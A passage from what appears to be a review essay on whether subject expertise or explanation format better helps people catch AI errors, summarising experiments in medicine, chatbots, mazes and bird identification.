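where p is the probability that the AI is right, q is the chance that a check catches and corrects an error, B is the value of a right answer and c is the cost of checking. If an AI is wrong one time in five and a check never fails, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a right answer pays 50 cents, but only 0.2 cents when it pays one cent. Subject knowledge matters here because it raises q. A novice who can't recognise an error gains nothing from checking, however short the explanation is. The inequality also implies that people have less reason to check as an AI becomes more accurate.

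Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

In the first experiment, people who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference at either difficulty, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, highlighting reduced over-reliance. Solving a maze that size takes a long search, while following a coloured line through it is fairly quick.

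The researchers then wrote the same route out in words ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace onto the maze. People given these directions over-relied more than people with highlighted routes and about as much as people who saw only the suggestion. In a small follow-up, the highlighted line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the last experiment, people gave up more of their potential reward to get an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

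Vasconcelos and colleagues make a good case that over-reliance depends partly on effort. But they chose mazes because the task needs no specialised knowledge, so their experiments cannot show that an explanation makes up for a lack of it. Every participant already knew that a path cannot cross a wall, and every wrong explanation contained that error. Outside these experiments, explanations of wrong answers often contain no error that obvious.

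This may also explain an apparent conflict with the experiment on guessing professions from biographies, where highlighted words seemed to help with easy cases but not hard ones. A highlighted route through a maze lets people see whether the answer is right, even when the maze is large and hard to solve. But highlighting a few words in an ambiguous biography does not show which profession is correct, so biographies that are harder to classify are also harder to check.

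### Arrows on chest X-rays

Reading an X-ray involves both search and recognition. A physician may overlook an abnormality that they would recognise if someone pointed to it. Arrows pointing to possible abnormalities could therefore help physicians who are not radiologists, even though the task depends on perception.

Gaube and colleagues tested this with internal and emergency medicine physicians and with radiologists. Each physician reviewed eight X-rays, each with a short patient history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Half of the X-rays, chosen at random for each physician, also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. A radiologist, not an AI, prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from a system called CHEST-AI and others that it came from an experienced colleague.

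Arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). These results do not show that arrows help only non-specialists, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ. The data can't rule out a zero effect for the radiologists, but they don't show that the effect is zero.

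The two gains should be compared by testing the difference between them, which is 2.25 points. The published regressions have no term for whether the effect of arrows depended on expertise, though they have one for whether it depended on the advice's supposed source. A rough calculation from the two p-values gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −5 to +9 points, so the data are compatible with arrows helping radiologists more. The study also had only 117 and 106 physicians in its two groups, short of its target of 128 in each. The radiologists had less room to improve, since they reached 94.6% with arrows and the AI label, compared with 86.8% for the other physicians. On the hardest X-ray, arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably too.

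A more serious problem for the view is that the physicians saw only correct advice, so agreeing with it always counted as accurate. The arrows could have raised accuracy just by making physicians readier to accept any diagnosis, without helping them check it. The effect of the AI label suggests this is a real possibility. The label contained no information about the X-ray, but in the regression it multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.10 when there were no arrows. That is close to the 2.30 for arrows when the label named a human. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues expect that these physicians would have too.

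### Gains among less experienced clinicians

Research on skin cancer also suggests that less experienced people gain most from AI help, but that pattern would appear even if nobody checked the AI's answers. Someone who copies an AI that is right 80% of the time gains 25 percentage points if they are right 55% of the time alone, but only five if they are right 75% of the time alone. To support the view that explanations let less trained people do the checking, a study has to show that the gain came from the explanation and not from copying a more accurate AI.

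In the best-known study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 people from 41 countries chose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions. More than half were dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. They diagnosed each image first alone and then with help from a ResNet34 image classifier. When they saw the classifier's probability for each diagnosis, without any explanation, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The classifier was right on 80.3% of test images, so copying it could have produced a gain of about this size.

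The study also tested similar images with known diagnoses as an explanation and found no improvement. People took 16.5 seconds on average to use these images, compared with 4.6 seconds for the probabilities, and they looked at fewer of them as the test went on. The lack of improvement is what we would expect from Vasconcelos and colleagues' account. Comparing a lesion with others takes about as much skill as diagnosing it, so the images did not make checking easier.

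Less experienced people gained more from the classifier's probabilities, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). The least experienced group changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the most experienced. The least experienced group also tended to accept the classifier's answer when it contradicted their own, even if they had been confident. Tschandl and colleagues then altered the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first in cases the classifier had got right. The median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3, and every experience group was vulnerable. Both results suggest that people were mostly following the classifier.

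Later reviews find the same pattern but don't separate these two causes. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, combined ten studies of image classifiers, including several versions of a system called Model Dermatology. With AI help, non-dermatologists found 79.3% of cancers instead of 66.3%, and correctly cleared 80.9% of harmless lesions instead of 70.1%. Dermatologists improved by about five and eight percentage points on the same measures. But most of the systems showed only their top diagnoses or a probability, and the only explanations any of them offered were similar images. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports larger gains for less experienced clinicians in five studies of AI support, but the improvements were statistically significant in only two.

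The clearest sign that people follow the AI's answers comes from a newer system called PanDerm. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians saw its probabilities for each diagnosis. Accuracy rose by 17% among clinicians with low competency, 12% among those with medium competency and 6% among those with high competency. With PanDerm's help, the clinicians reached an accuracy of 80%, while PanDerm alone reached 81%. This may well be good for patients, but it doesn't show that the clinicians can find the AI's errors.

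### Citations and worked steps in chatbot answers

The view is more likely to hold for language models, because many of their answers depend on facts that a reader can look up. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers prepared answers with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and showed them to participants as the answers of a fictional assistant. Some answers came with a written explanation, links to three sources, or both.

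| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations made people more willing to accept both. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a usable explanation should. When an explanation appeared alongside the sources, most of the reduction in accepted wrong answers disappeared, perhaps because the answer then seemed complete.

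The effect might have been larger if more people had opened the sources, but 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source still usually gave the wrong answer, but they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and did not open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

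Readers could check some of the explanations without looking anything up. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, and doing so takes no knowledge of South America. The lower acceptance rate supports the view, but it also shows how often people miss or ignore errors they have the knowledge to catch.

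Explanations helped less in the experiment with the 2 kg block. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about gardening, physics or medicine. The researchers had prepared a correct and an incorrect version of each answer. People rated the accuracy of both on a five-point scale, giving correct answers an average of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. Icons showing that the chatbot had used sources made no significant difference to these ratings, but nobody could open a source in a screenshot, so the icons could make an answer look more credible without making it easier to check.

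Checking became easier in two other tests. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates worked solutions to school maths problems, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had converted into several formats. Students who read the steps as plain text judged 73.5% of solutions correctly, and those who saw them as an interactive diagram judged 85.6% correctly. These scores are hard to interpret, because nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%. A better measure is how often students found the faulty step, which rose from 66.1% with text to 85.2% with the diagram. But these students had all taken maths beyond high school and could probably have solved the problems alone. The study also had no group that saw only the answers, so it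 can't show how much the steps themselves helped.

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing non-specialists. Its tool starts with a cited answer from OpenSciLM, a system that answers scientific questions from published papers, and uses GPT-5.1 to collect passages that support or contradict each claim. Showing the contradicting passages addresses the tenant's problem with the overriding clause. Fifteen graduate and medical students, nearly half of whom knew little about the topic, spent ten minutes reviewing a claim and then rewrote it to fit the evidence. A judge who did not know which tool they had used graded the rewritten claims 4.00 on average, compared with 2.87 when the students had used a chatbot that answers questions about papers. The students' experience of reading research seems to have helped them with unfamiliar topics, but the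 general public would not have that experience.

Specialists may skip the checking too. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false citations in research papers, surveyed 30 peer reviewers and found that 23 did not thoroughly check references. They presumably knew enough to do so, which suggests that the effort of checking deters experts as well as novices.

### When less trained people can do the checking

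The view is correct when a wrong answer leaves a flaw in its explanation that the overseer already knows enough to recognise, such as a route that goes through a wall or a quotation that does not appear in its source. The knowledge needed depends on the flaw, so a person who can check an AI's arithmetic may not be able to judge its choice of formula. Reading more carefully will not help if the system can write an equally sound explanation for a wrong answer.

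Checking must also take little enough time and effort that people keep doing it, which becomes harder to achieve as an AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer must check 100 answers on average to find one mistake, and an organisation that rewards reviewers for speed should expect them to stop checking. Citations need to lead to real sources that a reader can open and understand, and to include any evidence against the answer. When reviewers can recognise a flaw but would struggle to find it, someone else could point it out, as a second AI does in debate.

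## The view that the explanation and its presentation matter more than the reader's training

An organisation can redesign a screen in a few weeks, but training a radiologist takes years. If the form and timing of an explanation affect oversight more than the reader's training does, it is better to start by redesigning the screen.

The first evidence for this view is that explanations did not make some experts more accurate. These experts included the primary care physicians in the dermatology experiments and the group, mostly dermatologists, who saw similar images of skin lesions. If subject knowledge were enough to make an explanation usable, the explanations should have helped them.

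Similar groups of people also do better or worse when only the display changes. A drawn route through a maze led to less over-reliance than written directions. Links to sources made people accept fewer wrong chatbot answers, while written explanations made them accept more.

The effect of format is easier to establish than the effect of expertise, though it could still be the smaller of the two. Researchers can assign people to formats at random, so a difference in accuracy comes either from the format or from chance. Comparisons between professions also reflect other differences between the groups, because researchers can't randomly assign people to ten years of medical practice.

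### Three formats for radiologists

The best evidence for this view comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The radiologists typed their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list.

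One group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation; a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each; or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Radiologists | AI's diagnosis right | Gain over no AI, in points | Wrong diagnoses overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
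| Diagnosis alone | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (p = 0.150) | 69–75% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (p = 0.446) | 20–37% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (p = 0.001) | 70% |

Readers given step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those given the diagnosis alone (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points higher than those given the list (p = 0.004). Readers who knew more also benefited. On cases from their own subspecialty, radiologists with step-by-step advice scored 13 points higher than those without AI.

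The list of five diagnoses did not reliably help, even though physicians are used to weighing several possibilities. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave it in 63% of cases if its justification was correct and in 80% if its justification was incorrect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses.

Radiologists scored 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the diagnosis alone, but this lead is harder to interpret because asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its presentation. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One more correct answer in 20 can raise the score of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to five points, so better advice could explain much of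 the lead.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of format from the effect of correctness and got mixed results. In a regression that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the diagnosis alone (p = 0.016). They then kept only the cases in which GPT-4 had been right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy on these was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They note that this check leaves out the cases where the advice differed most. But those are also the cases where the effects of format and correctness are hardest to tell apart.

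Adjusting for differences between the radiologists, such as experience and computer skills, raises another doubt. Spitzer and colleagues report an adjusted lead over the diagnosis alone of 7.0 points (p = 0.081). This is close to the unadjusted estimate, but the confidence interval now includes zero. However, they print the same figures for a comparison with the group that had no AI, and the figures may belong there. The three formats led that group by 12.2, 5.0 and 2.5 points before adjustment, and adjusted leads of 15.1, 7.0 and 3.9 would follow the same pattern. If the figures do belong there, the adjusted lead over the diagnosis alone would be about eight points, and the p-value of 0.081 would not apply to it.

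The override rates matter more for oversight. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct. Yet radiologists overrode wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (70%) as with the diagnosis alone (69% when its brief explanation was incorrect and 75% when it was correct). They accepted right diagnoses more often with step-by-step reasoning (91–94%) than with the diagnosis alone (81–90%). By the definition used here, that could make step-by-step reasoning slightly usable, even though it did not help radiologists catch wrong diagnoses. They also accepted right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%), which we would not expect if they were checking the steps.

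The experiment is good evidence that a poor format can make experts worse at rejecting errors, and weaker evidence that a good format makes them better at it. It can't show that format matters more than training, because all the participants were radiologists. In every group, the radiologists were less accurate than GPT-4 alone.

### Why explanations often don't fit experts' work

Experts may ignore an explanation they can understand. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed research on this and found that designers often assume experts know some data science. For example, officials in education and employment services could not use charts and dashboards that required statistical skills they had never needed in their jobs. In interviews across 30 organisations, people described explanations mainly as a tool engineers used to find faults in models.

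Other explanations are readable but don't match how experts reason. Physicians often compare a patient with earlier patients, and those who tried an AI system for diagnosing breast cancer found its predictions hard to use without that comparison. Experts also skip explanations that repeat what they already know. In a medical triage experiment that Simkute describes, healthcare professionals mostly ignored the explanations, either because they were short of time or because they already trusted the system.

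More knowledge would not solve these problems, which supports the view. But an explanation detailed enough for a specialist may overwhelm a beginner, so designers need to know who the readers are to choose a good format.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed that expert and novice data scientists can treat the same explanations differently. They asked 12 experts and 11 novices to think aloud while exploring a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Everyone received a tutorial and a set of charts of the model's SHAP feature weights, and afterwards answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

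The novices relied on the charts, studying each one closely, returning to it before answering and treating it as the truth about the data. The experts began with their own hypotheses, looked at a typical chart or two and skimmed the rest. Many wrote their own code to check a point instead. Some distrusted SHAP because they couldn't tell how it calculated its values, and some thought a simpler graph would do. Several wrongly attributed problems in the data or the model to SHAP, and only two experts clearly avoided this mistake.

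The novices scored 80.9% on the questions and the experts 74.2%. This gap is about two thirds of one question, which is weak evidence that careful reading beats expertise. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap from 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices' favour. The questions also rewarded attention to the charts, so someone who read every chart carefully would do well whether or not the model deserved to be trusted. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores to different styles of analysis more than to ability.

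A study of 23 people can reveal ways of working that a large experiment would miss, including the experts' reasons for setting the charts aside, but it can't show how common those reasons are. This study also can't show which group would catch more of an AI's errors, because the researchers did not compare right predictions with wrong ones. The groups differed in their skill with data and AI, not in their knowledge of shipwrecks.

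One novice's remark shows why that second kind of knowledge matters. The novice recalled from a chart that men had been more likely to survive than women, and decided that a prediction fitted this pattern, when in fact women were far more likely to survive. Anyone who had heard that women and children went to the lifeboats first would have had a reason to check the chart again.

### Seeing the AI's answer first or last

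Presentation includes the timing of the AI's answer. A reviewer who sees the answer before looking at the case may search for evidence that supports it, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

Xu and colleagues tested this in the dermatology experiments. Half the participants first diagnosed each image without the AI's advice, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The others saw the image and the advice together, answered, and then answered again with the advice hidden. The order made almost no difference to final accuracy, which differed by 0.5 points among lay people (p = 0.650) and 2.0 points among physicians (p = 0.572).

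However, Xu and colleagues report that both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its advice first. If average accuracy stayed the same, they must have done slightly better when the AI was right. With an AI as accurate as the one lay people used, a one-point gain on its right answers would cancel a five-point loss on its wrong ones.

Seeing the advice first also seemed to make more people deferential, meaning that they got answers right only when the AI was right. Among lay people, the deferential share rose by 8.4 points on average, which was not significant after adjustment. The largest rise, 19.0 points, was among physicians who saw written explanations, but each condition had so few physicians that this is a difference of only three or four people. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, though their results support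 this only weakly.

In an experiment that Simkute describes, Buçinca and colleagues added steps that made people think before accepting an explanation. People who saw ordinary explanations accepted more wrong advice than either those who went through these steps or those who saw no explanation. But participants disliked the extra steps, and Simkute warns that people may abandon a system that always slows them down.

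Some research appears to support showing the AI's advice first. Spitzer and colleagues cite work on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but did little if they came afterwards. The two findings are compatible if people are harder to sway once they have an answer. Late advice would then correct fewer of their mistakes and introduce fewer new ones. Which order is better depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm its errors do.

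Reviewers who commit to an answer first have to do the whole task each time, so they lose much of the time the AI could have saved. Committing first also protects only people whose own answers are fairly reliable. In the dermatology experiments, physicians who answered first were usually wrong, and a beginner may only be guessing.

### What explanations add on average

A single experiment can favour a format by chance, so it helps to look at many together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

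People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither result depended significantly on the type of participant or on whether the AI gave an explanation or a confidence score. The analysis therefore gives little support to the view that explanations or expert readers are enough by themselves.

Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison of experiments with and without explanations is coarse. Heat maps and worked solutions both count as explanations, and the two groups of experiments differ in many other ways. There were also too few studies to test how such factors combine, so explanations could help some readers and harm others without changing the average.

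Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made a more precise comparison, using experiments in which some people saw only the AI's answer and others also saw an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, explanations raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), or about 1.4 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even this may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with a low risk.

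Haag also compared feature weights, counterfactuals and similar examples, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. This is probably the most direct evidence against the view, which implies that some types should work clearly better than others. The results were also fairly consistent. After Haag removed five unusual results, only about 15% of the variation among the rest exceeded what chance would produce, so large effects of format are unlikely within this set of studies. The analysis did not cover step-by-step reasoning from language models, though, so it doesn't contradict the radiology result.

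*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later analysis that covers newer systems. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from working with an AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, the gain is measured against people working alone, not against people who saw an AI's prediction without an explanation, and the researchers describe the finding as exploratory. Crowd workers gained less than other participants (p < 0.001), so the type of participant also seemed to matter.

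Two recent experiments suggest that wording can change how much people follow an AI without making them better at choosing when to follow it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when a language model presented its reasons as a story or a persuasive case. Much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, and accuracy did not improve.

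*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations slightly raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. The share rose by 2.1 points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. But the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

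### Using knowledge and supplying it

People who think subject knowledge comes first can accept most of this evidence. They reply that presentation helps readers apply the knowledge they already have but cannot make up for its absence. An arrow on an X-ray, for example, is useful to someone who can recognise what it points to. A radiologist can check each step of an AI's reasoning against years of experience, but a lay person has no such experience and is left with more claims to take on trust.

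An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe supports this reply. It tested different tasks with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, more than either achieved alone.

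Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People improved on the AI when identifying birds in photographs but fell short of it when detecting fake reviews. The presentation was the same in both tasks, so it can't explain the difference. But the tasks differ in more than people's skill. A photograph usually shows the features that identify a bird, while a well-written fake review may contain no sign that it is fake.

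De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025), in *Can Less Be More?*, compared two displays and two levels of training in a small study. Eleven physicians and ten medical students decided how to treat forearm fractures in children. One display recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons. The other made no recommendation and let people test their own ideas, with feedback on each. Some designers favour this approach because it keeps people thinking.

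When the system was wrong, the students tended to do worse with the display that let them test their own ideas, while the physicians did not. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.211), so it is only a hint. But it makes sense, because people need some knowledge to come up with ideas worth testing.

The reply goes too far if it implies that a display can never teach. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and looked for experiments that told people the correct answer after each case. People given both explanations and this feedback tended to do better with the AI than either did alone (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). Only 24 results came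 from experiments with both, and no study had randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

If feedback does have this effect, it may be partly because readers learn from it about the subject and about where the AI tends to fail. Feedback also requires someone to know the correct answers, which an organisation may have for past cases but not for current ones. A better display may be all that reviewers need if they do well alone but ignore the AI's explanations, but it is unlikely to be enough if they do little better than chance without the AI, as people did with the hotel reviews.

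## Whether expertise protects against a wrong explanation

The three views predict different results when an AI is wrong but its explanation is convincing. Experts should reject far more of these answers than novices do if subject knowledge matters most, but a convincing display should mislead both groups if presentation matters most. Some experiments found that experts followed wrong advice at high rates, while others, including the dermatology experiments, found that it had little effect on them.

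Expertise could protect people in two ways. Experts are more likely to have the right answer before they see the AI's, and they may also be more likely to keep it when the AI disagrees. On a question with many possible answers, people who start out wrong will rarely find the right answer after wrong advice. Their accuracy on the AI's errors is therefore roughly

u · k

where u is their unaided accuracy and k is the share of their right answers that they keep. In an invented example, an expert has u = 0.8 and a novice has u = 0.4, and both have k = 0.5. The expert is right on 40% of the AI's errors and the novice on 20%, although each gives up half of their right answers. Only a difference in k would show that expertise helps people resist a convincing explanation.

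### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians to review the eight chest X-rays that a later study used to test arrows. Each physician received right advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. Here too, humans wrote the advice, but some physicians believed it came from an AI. Each wrong diagnosis came with plausible written findings that served as an explanation.

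The radiologists were 40.10 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 37.53 points more accurate. These similar gaps don't necessarily mean that wrong advice swayed specialists about as much as non-specialists, because the researchers counted physicians as accurate if they accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. The gap is therefore r − (1 − w), where r and w are the shares of right and wrong advice that they accepted. It would be zero for both a perfect overseer and someone who tossed a coin each time.

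The results for individual physicians, which allow a better comparison, show that radiologists were much better than the other physicians at telling right advice from wrong. Among the radiologists, 28.26% rejected both pieces of wrong advice, 44.20% rejected one, and 27.54% accepted both. On average, they accepted about 50% of wrong advice and, adding the 40.10-point gap, about 90% of right advice. By the same calculation, the other physicians accepted about 62% of wrong advice and 75% of right advice. The difference between the two rates was about 41 points for radiologists and 13 for the others.

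They still accepted half of the wrong advice. Even this may overstate their accuracy, because physicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as accurate whatever diagnosis they gave instead. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but labeling it as AI advice made no significant difference to their accuracy.

Nobody diagnosed the X-rays before seeing the advice, so we can't tell whether radiologists rejected more wrong advice because they knew the right diagnosis more often or because they were better at sticking to it. All the advice came with findings, so we also can't tell how much the findings added to the effect of the diagnosis alone.

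### Three levels of experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists who were inexperienced, moderately experienced or very experienced. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

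| Readers | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: internal and emergency medicine physicians | 75% | 38% |
| X-rays: radiologists | 90% | 50% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The X-ray figures come from the calculation above. They are not directly comparable with the mammography figures, because the mammogram readers had to choose the right category, not just reject the wrong one.

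When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of mammogram readers were about equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, concludes that experience weakened the effect of wrong suggestions but didn't remove it. It also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

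These results compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided readings, so they don't show which kind of protection the experienced readers had. A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does show this, because its nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

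Without the AI, the very experienced readers did no better on these scans than the inexperienced. But their overall results, unlike those of the inexperienced, did not change when the AI raised false alarms. This is the clearest sign that experience can help people keep a right answer, but there were probably only three readers in each group, so one unusually stubborn reader could account for much of the difference.

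### Explanations that should have exposed a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model is unreliable. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a systematically biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

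The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These clinicians must have known that low bone density does not cause pneumonia. But they also had to notice what the explanation highlighted and conclude from it that the prediction was unreliable, which takes attention and perhaps some AI literacy.

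Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased model. The 2.3-point benefit was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The explanations could therefore have made the harm slightly worse or undone more than half of it, though not all of it. The experiment can't show whether expertise helped, because it did not compare clinicians with people who knew less.

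### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

An AI can give a wrong explanation for a right answer, or an explanation that fits a wrong answer. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) varied the correctness of answers and explanations independently. They asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. A short identification test sorted them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. For each person, the AI was right about six birds and wrong about the other six, and three explanations in each set were correct.

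Some people saw written explanations, which counted as incorrect if they misdescribed the species the AI had named. For example, one wrongly described the cerulean warbler as having a grey head. Other people saw three similar photographs, which counted as correct if they all showed the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong one.

When the AI was wrong, experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did. Morrison and colleagues suggest that three consistent photographs make an answer look more certain. The difference supports the view that presentation affects how well experts resist a wrong answer.

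The written explanations test more directly whether experts catch bad reasons, since a false description of a species should warn them that something is wrong. But when the AI was wrong, experts kept their right answers 9 points less often with a false description than with an accurate one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They may have missed the false detail, or not known the species well enough to notice it.

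Mismatched photographs also did harm when the AI was right. Non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 26 percentage points less often when the photographs did not match it (p = 0.01), and experts did so 16 points less often (p = 0.10). False written descriptions made almost no difference to non-experts. This makes sense because anyone can see that three photographs show different birds, but noticing a false description of a warbler takes knowledge of warblers.

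When the AI was wrong, experts kept their right answers significantly more often than non-experts with both kinds of explanation. But the published accuracy figures imply that non-experts working alone identified only 21 of 336 birds correctly in the written condition and 25 of 300 in the photograph condition. The AI got only some of these birds wrong, so the estimate of how often non-experts kept a right answer rests on very few decisions. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for experts with a different statistical model, but it reanalysed data from the same 136 people, so it is not a replication.

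Overall, the experts were more accurate with the AI's help. Their accuracy rose from about 48% to 57% with written explanations and from 46% to 55% with photographs, both above the AI's own 50%. Non-experts improved far more but stayed below the AI, reaching 46% with written explanations and 43% with photographs.

### Years of practice and tested skill

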